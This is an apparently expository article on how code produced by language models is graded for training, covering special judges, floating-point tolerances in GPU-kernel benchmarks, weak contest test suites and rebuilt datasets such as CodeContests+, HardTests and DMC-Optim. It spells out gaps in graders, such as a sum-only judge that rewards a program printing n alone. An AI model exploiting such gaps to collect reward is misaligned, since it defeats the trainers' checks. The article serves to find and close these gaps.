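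For n = 10 and k = 3, the sample output is `4 2 4`. A simple program prints k − 1 ones followed by the remainder, if the remainder is odd and positive. Otherwise, it tries k − 1 twos and a positive even remainder. For this pair it prints `2 2 6`, which is also correct, but exact match rejects it. Ignoring order, as the APPS grader does, wouldn't help because the numbers are different. There are six correct lines for this pair, and 39,249 for n = 100 and k = 4. To pass exact match, a program would have to print the same line as the reference solution for every pair in the test.

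A complete judge checks the count, positivity, parity and sum of the printed integers, as well as the YES or NO:

```python
import sys

def lines(path):
    return [s.split() for s in open(path) if s.strip()]

def valid(n, k, a):
    return (len(a) == k                        # count
            and all(x > 0 for x in a)          # positivity
            and len({x % 2 for x in a}) == 1   # parity
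            and sum(a) == n)                   # sum

def judge():
    ref, out = iter(lines("stdout.txt")), iter(lines("answer.txt"))
    for n, k in lines("stdin.txt")[1:]:
        want, got = next(ref), [w.upper() for w in next(out)]
        if got != want:                        # YES or NO
            return False
        if want == ["YES"]:
            next(ref)                          # skip the reference's integers
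            if not valid(int(n), int(k), [int(x) for x in next(out)]):
                return False
    return next(out, None) is None             # no extra lines

sys.exit(0 if judge() else 1)
```

This judge takes only the YES or NO from the reference output and works out everything else from the input. If it lacked one of the checks, it would accept wrong answers. For n = 10 and k = 3, these are examples:

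| Missing check | Wrong output that passes | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Count | `10` | One integer instead of three |
| Positivity | `0 0 10` | Zero is not positive |
| Parity | `1 1 8` | Odd and even integers together |
| Sum | `2 2 2` | The sum is 6 |
| YES or NO | `NO` | A sum exists |

The judge in the paper's illustration is a single line that compares the sum of the printed numbers with the sum of the reference's numbers. Zheng and colleagues presumably shortened it for the picture. As written, it would accept the wrong outputs in the first three rows. A program could then work out which pairs have a solution, print n by itself for each of those, and earn the full reward. Adding tests wouldn't expose this program, because the judge would leave out the same checks on every test.

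An incomplete judge can also accept a program with an ordinary bug. Suppose a program uses the simple method above but doesn't check that the remainder is positive. For n = 8 and k = 7 the right answer is NO, but this program prints YES and `2 2 2 2 2 2 -4`. The complete judge rejects this output both because the reference answer is NO and because −4 is negative. A judge that checked only the count, parity and sum of the printed integers would accept it, because all three are correct.

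### How a model writes and checks a judge

Writing thousands of judges by hand would take a lot of work, so ScaleBox has a language model write them. The model is given the problem, an example of another problem with its judge, and a suggestion to use the reference output to save computation. This is useful when the answer must be the best possible, such as any shortest route between two towns. The judge can check that the printed route exists and is as long as the reference route, without finding the shortest route. But if the reference route isn't the shortest, the judge will accept wrong routes of the same length.

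*Solvita* (2026), a system in which several model-driven agents work on contest problems, takes the opposite approach. Its prompt forbids the judge to read the reference answer, so the judge has to check the conditions in the problem statement directly or recompute the answer with a simple, slow method. This protects the judge from mistakes in the reference, but the slow method is practical only on small inputs.

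ScaleBox then tests each new judge. The judge must accept the reference solution's output and reject empty or known wrong outputs. If the judge fails, the model writes another. This catches broken judges but can easily miss incomplete ones. A judge that checked only the sum would accept the reference solution's output, reject an empty output, and reject every wrong output with a different sum. It would fail the test only if the known wrong outputs included one with the right sum.

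Other developers search for such gaps more actively. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model write three judges and 40 test cases, each with a plausible output and the verdict it should receive, then keeps the judge that performs best on those cases. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has a model attack the judge with wrong outputs that look valid, to see if the judge accepts them, and correct outputs that look unusual, to see if it rejects them.

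The attacking model may be wrong about which outputs are correct, so Shi and colleagues restrict these attacks to very small inputs, require step-by-step reasoning, and have a second model check the result before the judge is changed. Human experts step in for fewer than 5% of problems, mostly hard ones. For some of these, judging an answer is itself hard, such as when it requires deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

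Fu and colleagues measured how often a model produces a usable judge. They took 700 problems that need one and counted a judge as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 generated tests. The model's first attempt was valid for 334 problems, and a further review by a model raised that number to 426, or 61%. The review mainly added stricter validity checks and more reasonable tolerances, which suggests that the first versions often lacked checks.

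### How accurate the judges are

Zheng and colleagues measured their judges on 27 problems from a benchmark of difficult contest problems that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AetherCode*, introduced. Experts had written or reviewed the judges for that benchmark, so there was a standard to compare against. Four models each made up to 20 attempts at a judge for every problem. Zheng and colleagues then ran the usable judges on 269 correct and 260 wrong submissions:

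| Model that wrote the judges | True positive rate | True negative rate | Wrong submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 84.2% | 15.8% |

On problems with several correct answers, exact match rejects many correct programs, but a program that prints exactly the reference output on every test is rarely wrong unless the tests are weak. The judges accept at least 90% of the correct submissions but also between 11.5% and 15.8% of the wrong ones, so they reduce false negatives but introduce false positives.

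As with GPT-Neo on APPS, the damage depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the model being trained writes 1,000 programs and DeepSeek-V3.2's judges grade them. If 500 are correct, the judges accept 450 correct programs and about 68 wrong ones. If only 100 are correct, they accept 90 correct programs and about 122 wrong ones. Most of the rewarded programs are wrong when the solve rate is below about 13%.

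This calculation may be too pessimistic for an ordinary training set. The 27 problems are unusually hard to judge, and many wrong programs from a model in training crash or print something that any judge would reject. The sample is also small. With about ten wrong submissions per problem, if the judge for just one problem accepted everything, the true negative rate would fall by nearly four points, most of the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

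Wrong programs can also pass because the test inputs are too easy. Shi and colleagues examined 1,000 problems with special judges and improved the judges and the test inputs separately. Better judges raised the true negative rate from 82.1% to 84.0% and the true positive rate from 95.5% to 96.6%. Adding inputs designed to break wrong programs then raised the true negative rate to 96.1%, so easy inputs accounted for most of the wrong programs that had passed on those problems.

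### What the judges did for training

To test the effect on training, Zheng and colleagues used GRPO to train the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step thinking mode turned off, sampling eight programs per problem. The full training set had 26,000 Python problems with at least five tests each, including the 2,800 that needed a special judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the judges. A second training set contained only the 1,200 special-judge problems whose reference solution failed exact match but passed the new judge.

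The researchers trained on each set twice, once with exact match alone and once with the judges. They then measured the share of LiveCodeBench problems that the model solved in one attempt, averaged over four attempts per problem:

| Training set | Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 (279 problems) | LiveCodeBench v6 (170 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 problems | Exact match | 27.24% | 27.94% |
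| 1,200 problems | With judges | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| 26,000 problems | Exact match | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| 26,000 problems | With judges | 38.17% | 36.03% |

On the small set, the judges added 5.91 points on v5 and 4.41 on v6. This set is close to the best case for the judges, because Zheng and colleagues selected problems where even the reference solution fails exact match. On such a problem, all eight programs often get a reward of 0 however many are correct, so the model learns nothing from the group. If one correct program happens to print the reference output, it gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other correct programs get −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. The model is then rewarded for guessing which valid answer the reference solution prints.

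On the full set, the gains were 0.98 points on v5 and 1.91 on v6, or about three more problems solved on each. If exact match mainly wastes problems, a small gain is expected, since the 1,200 problems are less than 5% of the full set. Zheng and colleagues call the effect disproportionately large, but they give only one result per setting, and differences of this size could be due to chance. The two versions of LiveCodeBench also cover overlapping periods, so they are not fully independent tests.

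The experiment doesn't include a run on the full set with the 2,800 special-judge problems removed. Removing them would be the easiest alternative to writing judges, and would avoid the false positives that judges introduce. Without this comparison, it's unclear how much of the gain on the full set, if any, requires the judges.

The repository describes special judges only for stdin/stdout tasks, so they don't help grade a function that may correctly return any of several values. If the classifying model misclassifies a problem with several correct answers as having only one, ScaleBox still grades it by exact match alone. The judge also receives only the finished output, so it can't grade interactive problems, in which a program sends queries and receives replies while it runs. Zhou and colleagues generate a separate kind of judge for those. Zheng and colleagues note that they have not yet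 tested larger models or other programming languages on a large scale.

### Tolerance in GPU-kernel tasks

Some tasks can't be graded without a tolerance. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Floating-point arithmetic rounds at each step, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark whose verdicts also serve as training rewards, therefore uses an `allclose` comparison like the one in the APPS grader. Its absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones, according to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026). In one task, the correct values are all around 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) tested the comparison on kernels with deliberate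 faults and found that it missed 16.9% of all faults and 78.6% of those affecting numerical precision. Tightening the tolerance helps only partly, because the normal error depends on the operation. *MKEvolve* (2026) measured errors in correct 16-bit kernels that ranged from about 0.00003 for one operation to 0.5 for another, so a single limit will be too loose for some kernels or too strict for others. The choice of inputs also matters, and *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that KernelBench draws five random inputs of one fixed shape. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) recommends adding checks that need no tolerance, such as whether a kernel handles other shapes and gives the same result when run twice.

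## CodeContests: wrong and slow programs that pass every test

A grader that compares outputs perfectly can still reward a wrong program. While building AlphaCode, a 2022 system for solving contest problems, researchers at DeepMind measured how often this happens. AlphaCode can write a million programs for one problem, so it has many chances to produce a wrong one that passes, and the researchers didn't want to count such programs as solutions.

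### Fifty accepted programs, checked by hand

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* compares three datasets: APPS, HumanEval (a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks) and CodeContests, which the team assembled from Codeforces and older collections. For each dataset, the researchers picked 50 random problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had solved, according to the tests. They then examined one accepted program per problem by hand:

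| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow | Correct but too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – | – |
| CodeContests before the added tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% | 26% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% | 42% |

(The last column is the difference between the two before it. Most HumanEval tasks have no time limit.)

Later papers often cite the 46%, sometimes incorrectly. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the share of accepted programs that are correct but too slow, but the original figure also includes wrong programs. Of the 50 programs, 2 were wrong, 21 (42%) were correct but too slow and 27 were good. Before the CodeContests team added tests, only 6 of 50 were good.

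These percentages are shares of accepted programs, and they are rough: 2 wrong programs out of 50 is compatible with a true share from about 1% to 13%. The rows also aren't strictly comparable, because the model made 10,000 attempts per problem on APPS, 200 on HumanEval and a million on CodeContests. With a million attempts, the figures for APPS and HumanEval would probably have been worse.

### Making new tests from old ones

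The original tests were weak partly because Codeforces cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters, so the complete ones are short. The AlphaCode team added more by *mutation*, which works as follows:

1. Take an existing input and change it at random, by flipping bits in a binary string, raising or lowering integers, or swapping and replacing characters.
2. Run 30 correct human solutions on the new input.
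3. If all 30 print the same output, keep the input and store that output as the expected one.

The team repeated this for each problem until it had 200 new tests or had used 10 hours of processor time. For 6.3% of problems it couldn't reach 200.

Solutions can agree on an input that is invalid. In the exercise about the largest number, mutation could turn `3 / 4 9 2` into `2 / 4 9 2`, which is invalid because three numbers follow a count of two. A solution that reads two numbers prints 9, and so does one that reads the whole line, so the invalid test stays. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, later checked the tests against the problem statements and found that only 67.1% were valid.

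Invalid tests can make the grader reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that, for 35 of the 122 CodeContests test problems with Python solutions, at least one of the dataset's own correct solutions failed the tests. Some failures came from invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem statement specifies a positive integer, and others came from problems with several right answers.

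Requiring all 30 solutions to agree can also discard useful tests. A contest site accepted these solutions, but some may still have bugs. If an input triggers a bug in one of them, the outputs disagree and the procedure discards the input. Suppose 5% of accepted solutions make the same mistake. The chance that 30 random ones all avoid it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the procedure would discard a test for that mistake about four times out of five.

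The 4% figure is also probably too low for the problems that developers train on. The researchers measured it on the validation set, where each problem has about 204 tests, compared with about 96 in the training set. They also removed every validation and test problem that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. They didn't do this for the training set, so a program that always prints YES may pass every test on some training problems.

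### A greedy program and a slow one

Suppose a problem gives the weights of up to 100 boxes, each between 1 and 1,000 kg. Two vans must carry all the boxes, and the program should print the smallest possible load for the heavier van. This program takes the boxes from heaviest to lightest and puts each one on the van that has less in it:

```python
n = int(input())
left = right = 0
for box in sorted(map(int, input().split()), reverse=True):
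    if left <= right:
        left += box
    else:
        right += box
print(max(left, right))
```

Programmers call this a *greedy* method because it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. The program correctly prints 13 for boxes of 8, 7, 6 and 5 kg, and it is right for every input with at most four boxes. With four boxes, the best split is either the heaviest against the other three or the heaviest and lightest against the middle two, and the program always finds the better of these.

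The program fails on the input `5 / 3 3 2 2 2`. It puts a 3 on each van, adds the 2s one at a time, and ends with loads of 7 and 5, so it prints 7. Putting both 3s on one van and all the 2s on the other gives 6 and 6.

If the original tests have at most four boxes, mutation can't produce a valid test that exposes this program, because changing the weights leaves the number of boxes the same, and raising the count without adding a weight makes the input invalid. A random list of twenty boxes would usually expose it.

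A program that tries every way of dividing the boxes and keeps the best always gives the right answer, and it passes the test with five boxes. With 20 boxes it has to try about 500,000 divisions, which is still feasible, but with 100 boxes it would have to try about 6 × 10²⁹. A good solution keeps a list of the loads that one van can have and updates it for each box. The total weight is at most 100,000 kg, so this takes at most 10 million steps.

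Only a test with many boxes distinguishes the slow program from the good one. Without such a test, both get a reward of 1 and the model learns nothing about efficiency from the problem, although finding an efficient method is the main difficulty in many contest problems. Mutation changes the values in a short input but rarely makes the input longer, which probably explains why so many slow programs survived in CodeContests.

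A large test input isn't always enough to expose a slow program. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program walks each path separately. In a random tree the paths are short, so the program is fast even when the tree is large. To expose it, someone has to think of testing a tree that is a single chain, which takes the program about 5 billion steps at 100,000 nodes.

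### Wrong programs that contest sites accepted

The official tests of programming contests also let wrong programs through, even though human organisers who know the usual mistakes write them. In *Who Judges the Judge*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2023) examined 541,552 solutions that had passed the platform's tests for 939 problems, and found wrong solutions for 43.4% of the problems. They found 3,440 bugs, about one for every 157 accepted solutions, so a typical accepted program was still very likely to be correct. They released the wrong programs, with inputs that expose them, as *TrickyBugs* (2023). *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) reports that the solutions came from the CodeContests dataset and the tests from the Japanese site AtCoder.

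Software developers often judge a test suite by its coverage. *Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and *branch coverage* is the share of its conditions' possible outcomes that occur during the tests. Liu and colleagues found that 88.2% of the wrong programs had perfect line coverage and 78.9% had perfect branch coverage.

The greedy program shows why these measures help so little. Given two boxes of 9 and 4 kg, it puts the first on the left van and the second on the right, so this one test runs every line and both branches of the condition. Coverage is 100%, but the mistake is in the method rather than in a particular line that a test could miss. Coverage also can't show that a programmer forgot a special case, because there is no line for that case.

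The *mutation score* is a stricter measure. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing `<=` with `>`, and counts how many of the changed versions fail the tests. (AlphaCode's mutation changes the inputs instead.) Of the wrong programs, 32.5% still had a perfect score. The score measures only whether the tests detect certain small changes to a program, so a high score doesn't mean that the original program was correct.

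Codeforces contestants have long earned points for finding missing tests. They "hack" a rival's program by finding a valid input on which it fails after it has passed an initial set of tests. Hort and Moonen counted 393,382 successful hacks up to November 2024. Hacks that produced a wrong answer were more than three times as common as those that made a program exceed its time limit.

### Coding agents as auditors

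Language models can now do this search. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) used five coding agents for it, which are language models that can write and run programs as they work. For each of 106 medium-difficulty AtCoder problems, an agent received the problem statement and one accepted solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs. It saw neither the official tests nor the programs under audit. The researchers then ran 20,375 accepted C++ programs on these inputs, taking up to the first 200 programs per problem.

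For each input, the expected output was the one that most of eight accepted solutions printed. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, checked that the input was valid. Xie and colleagues then removed doubtful cases. For one agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, the count went down like this:

| Stage | Programs left |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer or crashed on the agent's tests but not on the official ones | 746 |
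| After removing those that time out on the official tests | 736 |
| After removing failures that did not repeat | 729 |
| After correcting wrong expected outputs | 604 |
| After allowing for rounding | 589 |

Most of the wrong expected outputs came from a single problem, on which the majority of the eight accepted solutions disagreed with most other accepted programs. A comparison with 200 accepted programs cleared 123 programs that had looked wrong. Anyone who uses a few accepted solutions to produce expected outputs, as nearly all the datasets do, risks the same error.

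The remaining 589 programs, 2.9% of those audited, come from 74 of the 106 problems. The other agents each found between 514 and 597. Together the five found 906, or 4.4%. One of the researchers checked 203 of the 906 by hand and overturned none. The true number is probably higher, because the audit leaves out programs that are merely slow and drops a program if every input that broke it was invalid. The 4.4% figure isn't an estimate for AtCoder as a whole, since the sample covers only 8.9% of the accepted C++ programs for these problems.

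AtCoder's tests are not unusually weak. On 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6%, the agents' tests between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random tests 82.7%. (The researchers didn't count timeouts as catches, which explains most of the official tests' misses.) The official suites were slightly better than any one agent's, but the agents found different mistakes.

Other sites have the same problem. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models, given many attempts, could break over 5% of the full-score programs for about 30 problems on the Universal Online Judge.

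### What kinds of mistake get through

A language model sorted the 589 wrong programs by type:

| Mistake | Programs |
|---|---|
| Missing special case | 97 |
| Wrong greedy method | 73 |
| Off by one | 64 |
| Integer overflow | 62 |
| Reading or writing past the end of an array | 55 |
| Mistake at a boundary value | 55 |
| Wrong handling of ties | 33 |
| Wrong algorithm | 27 |
| Insufficient precision | 23 |
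| Other | 100 |

These counts are only a rough guide, because a different model that reclassified 60 of the programs agreed on just 43% of them. The types often overlap. A wrong greedy method is also a wrong algorithm, and an off-by-one mistake often shows only at a boundary.

A tiny input is enough to expose many mistakes. One AtCoder program looks for repeated pieces of text but misses a repeat of length one if it occurs only at the very start. It prints 0 for the text `aa`, where the answer is 1. Another program passed every official test of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), although it used zero to mean "no minimum set". In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find inputs that expose such mistakes, and they report that it broke this program with 14 bytes. The input set a minimum of zero, which the problem allows, but the program ignored it and reported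 that no solution exists.

Integer overflow occurs only when values are large. In C++ an ordinary integer usually has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A program that adds up the integers from 1 to n in such a variable gives the right answer for every n up to 65,535. At 65,536 the sum is too large, and the program typically prints −2,147,450,880. Python's built-in integers don't overflow, so this mistake matters more when developers train a model to write C++.

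Exposing an inefficient algorithm takes a large input, often with a particular structure. Deng and colleagues describe another USACO program that got full marks, for a problem about cows that play a version of rock, paper, scissors. The program solves the problem efficiently, then runs a pointless loop whose number of steps is the square of the largest number of cows with the same strategy. That number was never large enough in the official tests to matter. The trained model wrote a test in which all 200,000 cows have the same strategy. Every game is then a tie and the answer is zero, but the loop takes 40 billion steps.

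A suite therefore needs both tiny inputs and huge ones. Across Deng and colleagues' benchmarks, 66% to 89% of the valid inputs their model produced were smaller than a kilobyte, and 7% to 24% were a megabyte or more.

### Mutation on problems from 2026

AlphaCode's percentages come from a model that is weak by today's standards, and a better model writes fewer wrong programs for the tests to miss. Xie and colleagues collected 1,964 attempts by several current models at 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026. They found that 63 of the 596 programs that passed the sample tests in the problem statements (11%) were wrong, not counting slow ones. In 2022, 62% of the programs that passed the original CodeContests tests were wrong, although that suite had about 12 tests per problem.

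The researchers then tested how many of the 63 wrong programs each method could catch with 50 inputs per problem. AlphaCode's mutation method caught 50.5%, barely more than random inputs, which caught 45.3%. A coding agent's inputs caught 95.2%. Mutation was at a disadvantage because the researchers could start only from the sample tests and had three accepted solutions per problem instead of 30. All three figures may be too high, since a program counted as wrong only if one of the compared methods had exposed it.

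If a trainer used the mutated tests to score these 596 programs, about 31 wrong ones would get full reward, compared with about 3 if it used the agent's tests.

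## CodeContests+, HardTests and DMC-Optim: what stronger tests catch and what they cost

Adding tests to a suite catches more wrong programs, but any added test can be wrong. Under a pass-all reward, a single test with a wrong expected output rejects every correct program for the problem. If each test independently has a 1% chance of having a wrong expected output, a suite of 25 tests has a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a suite of 100 has a 63% chance. Developers who enlarge a suite therefore also have to make each test more reliable. Three teams that rebuilt the tests of public contest problems did this in different ways.

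### CodeContests+: generators and validators

Wang and colleagues replaced all the tests in CodeContests. For each problem, a language-model agent writes a *generator*, a program that produces test inputs. A short generator can produce inputs too large for a model to print itself, such as a graph with a million vertices. A second agent writes a *validator*, a program that checks whether an input meets the problem's constraints.

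For the problem of dividing up to 100 boxes between two vans, simplified versions could look like this:

```python
import random

def generate(n, kind, seed):
    random.seed(seed)
    if kind == "random":
        boxes = [random.randint(1, 1000) for _ in range(n)]
    else:                                     # "two_sizes"
        boxes = [random.choice([2, 3]) for _ in range(n)]
    return f"{n}\n{' '.join(map(str, boxes))}\n"

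def validate(text):
    first, second = text.splitlines()
    n, boxes = int(first), [int(x) for x in second.split()]
    return (1 <= n <= 100 and len(boxes) == n
            and all(1 <= x <= 1000 for x in boxes))
```

The second kind of input targets the greedy program, which gives a wrong answer for 99 boxes of 2 or 3 kg whenever the number of 3 kg boxes is even. About half of all seeds therefore expose it. The validator rejects inputs like `2 / 4 9 2`, which AlphaCode's procedure could let through.

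The generator agent first lists the constraints and the mistakes that contestants are likely to make. It then writes the generator and about 20 commands that run it with different sizes and types of input. When the validator rejects an input, the agent receives the reason and revises its program. The validator itself has to accept the sample inputs in the problem statement. This check catches a validator that is too strict but misses one that overlooks a constraint, and Wang and colleagues have no other automatic check for that. Their figure of 100% valid tests therefore means that every test passed its own validator.

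Running each command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each five times with different seeds gives 98. The expected outputs come from a known correct solution, and another agent writes special judges.

To compare the old and new tests, Wang and colleagues ran both on up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions for each of 10,166 problems, 1.72 million submissions in all. On more than 4,000 problems, the original tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the wrong ones. Problems with such tests are almost useless for training. Their high true negative rate is not evidence of quality, since any suite that rejects nearly everything has one. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to invalid tests and missing special judges.

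They then counted the problems on which both rates reach 90%. The largest version of CodeContests+ has almost twice as many such problems as the original. The smallest version has over 80% more than the original with only a quarter as many tests, so most of the improvement came from better tests and judges rather than from larger suites. The labels in this check come from the contest sites, which accept some wrong programs. A new test that correctly rejects one of those programs lowers the measured true positive rate.

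Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with each set of tests. On LiveCodeBench, the new tests gave a higher first-attempt solve rate on easy problems (96.5% against 95.8%), medium ones (81.2% against 78.6%) and hard ones (34.0% against 32.9%). They trained with the new tests only on problems where those tests had reached 90% on both rates, so the experiment measures the combined effect of better tests and problem selection.

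### HardTests: four kinds of input

He and colleagues built tests for 26,600 problems, with the language model GPT-4o writing the generators, validators and judges for about $0.23 per problem. HardTests, their dataset, has four kinds of input:

| Kind | How the model produces it | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Writes small inputs itself, imitating the samples | 10 |
| Random | Writes a function that draws inputs within the limits | 20 |
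| By answer | Writes one function for each kind of answer, such as YES and NO | 10 per answer |
| Hacking | Describes flawed programs, then writes functions for inputs on which they fail | 10 per function |

A problem gets either random inputs or inputs generated separately for each possible answer. The second kind is used when nearly all random inputs have the same answer. For example, if the task is to check whether a list is sorted, a random list of a thousand numbers almost never is, so a program that always prints NO would pass random tests.

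To get the expected outputs, He and colleagues run up to eight human solutions, look for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs, and keep the inputs on which those two agree. This discards fewer useful tests than AlphaCode's rule that 30 solutions must agree. If 5% of accepted solutions share a bug, two random ones both avoid it about 90% of the time. Both have it in only one pair in 400, and the wrong output then becomes the expected one.

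He and colleagues compared their tests with those of CodeContests and of TACO, a 2023 dataset for which a language model wrote the inputs directly. They sampled ten programs per problem from each of three models, on 1,253 problems, and obtained the true verdicts from Codeforces or from AtCoder's official tests. They also used human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and *recall* is another name for the true positive rate. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over four levels of difficulty:

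| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests, direct inputs only | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 42.4% / 92.3% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 80.9% / 97.7% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| Humans | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 62.7% / 94.2% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

For the smallest model, the inputs from generator programs raised precision by 37 points and lowered recall by less than one point. The hacking inputs helped especially on problems of the second difficulty level, raising precision from 53% to 95%. On the hardest problems, precision was only 56%, so 44% of the programs that would earn a reward are still wrong, compared with 89% with the CodeContests tests.

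The advantage disappears for human programs, where TACO's tests are slightly more precise but reject almost one correct program in five. He and colleagues attribute this to models more often writing programs that are correct but too slow. Of the wrong programs from the three models, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human programs. Large, specially structured inputs therefore matter more for training a model than for judging people's programs.

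Language models are not very good at producing such inputs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) measured how often tests from 15 models exposed different kinds of faults. GPT-4.1's tests exposed 42.0% of programs with wrong answers but 20.9% of those that were too slow, and every other model's tests also exposed a smaller share of the slow programs. These models are now old, and the coding agents that audited AtCoder in 2026 had the advantage of being able to run their programs.

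For the effect on training, He and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with GRPO and a pass-all reward on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. They measured the results on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| With TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| With HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

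Compared with no training, training with HardTests adds the equivalent of one solved problem on first attempts and nine over ten attempts. This is odd, because training on tests usually improves first attempts more. HardTests reports one short run per setting, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

They also tried *rejection sampling*, which means fine-tuning a model on its own solutions after filtering them with tests. The model scored 36.0% on first attempts after training on accepted solutions, 34.0% after training on rejected ones and 32.8% after training on a random mixture. All three are below the 38.5% it scored before this fine-tuning, and it's hard to see why the mixture did worse than rejected solutions alone.

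### DMC-Optim: what a new failure can mean

Chambon and colleagues, most of them at Meta, rebuilt CodeContests because they wanted to reward fast programs. A reward for speed is useless if wrong programs pass, since a program that skips half the work is often faster. Their dataset, DMC-Optim, has separate tests for correctness and for speed. It contains far fewer problems than the original:

| Stage | Problems left |
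|---|---|
| Original dataset | 12,275 |
| Without benchmark problems and faulty statements | 11,468 |
| With both correct and wrong Python solutions | 6,706 |
| With solutions confirmed by rerunning them | 3,928 |
| After adding correctness tests and filtering | 3,061 |
| With both kinds of new tests after all filters | 2,723 |

Of the 9,552 lost problems, 7,540 were removed because they lacked usable solutions for checking new tests. The correctness tests and their filters removed another 867.

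Given each problem's statement and one correct solution, a language model wrote ten test input generators per problem. Each generator produced 15 inputs, and Chambon and colleagues kept those inputs only if at least two human solutions gave identical outputs on all 15. This produced 430,215 correctness tests before the final filtering. A second round produced 352,740 larger tests for measuring speed.

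Suppose one of the new tests now fails a solution that the contest site accepted. There are three possible explanations, which the problem of the boxes can illustrate:

- **The test is bad.** It lists 101 boxes, and the solution has room for only 100, as the problem statement allows.
- **The solution is mislabelled.** It is the greedy program, and the contest site's tests missed its mistake.
- **The problem is unsuitable.** It asks which boxes go on which van, and the solution prints a valid division that differs from the expected one.

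The grader reports a failure in all three cases, but a developer should delete the test in the first, relabel the solution in the second, and write a special judge or drop the problem in the third. Deleting a good test lets wrong programs pass again, and keeping a bad one makes the grader reject correct programs.

If several different tests reject the same few solutions, those solutions probably have a bug, but if one test rejects most of the solutions, the test is probably bad. Neither inference is certain, because many contestants can make the same mistake and a model can write many tests that break the same constraint.

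Chambon and colleagues examined cases by hand. In the table, the original tests accepted all the solutions labelled correct, and the last two columns show what happened when the new tests were added, before filtering:

| Finding | Wrong solutions accepted | "Correct" solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| New tests expose wrong programs, including three labelled correct | 32.91% → 0% | 98.28% |
| Valid tests expose bugs in solutions labelled correct | 0% → 0% | 92.67% |
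| Hard problem with details that the original tests missed | 20.28% → 3.00% | 80.52% |
| An input breaks the problem's constraints | 27.59% → 0% | 48.00% |
| Inputs are so large that correct programs time out | 5.26% → 0% | 11.76% |
| Tests still reject most solutions after filtering | 1.99% → 0% | 18.18% |

The false positive rate alone can't distinguish good tests from bad ones. It is zero in the first row, where the tests are good, and also in the last three, where the tests reject most correct solutions.

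The third row is hard to interpret. The problem has 154 solutions labelled correct, and the new tests reject 30 of them. Chambon and colleagues kept the problem because their inspection suggested that the original tests had missed many subtleties, but they don't report a verdict on each of the 30. The new tests wrongly reject none of these solutions if all 30 have bugs, and about one in five if all 30 are correct. The fall from 100% to 80.52% is therefore an upper limit on the share wrongly rejected.

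Inspecting thousands of problems by hand would take too long, so Chambon and colleagues apply fixed limits:

1. They delete a new test if more than 20% of the correct solutions time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different output. They limit how many tests each rule can delete, so a few bad inputs don't cost the problem its whole suite.
2. They drop correct solutions that fail the remaining tests, and wrong solutions that pass them.
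3. They drop the problem if fewer than five correct solutions remain, if more than 25% of them were lost, or if at least 5% of the original wrong solutions still pass.

The problem in the third row is within these limits. Stricter limits would give cleaner labels but would mostly keep easy problems whose original tests were already adequate, while looser limits would keep more hard problems and more bad tests.

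A random sample of 300 problems gives a better idea of the typical effect. The new tests, available for 257 of them, cut the average false positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11% before filtering. The average share of "correct" solutions accepted also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. This drop was very uneven, with no change on 121 problems and a fall of more than 50 points on 20.

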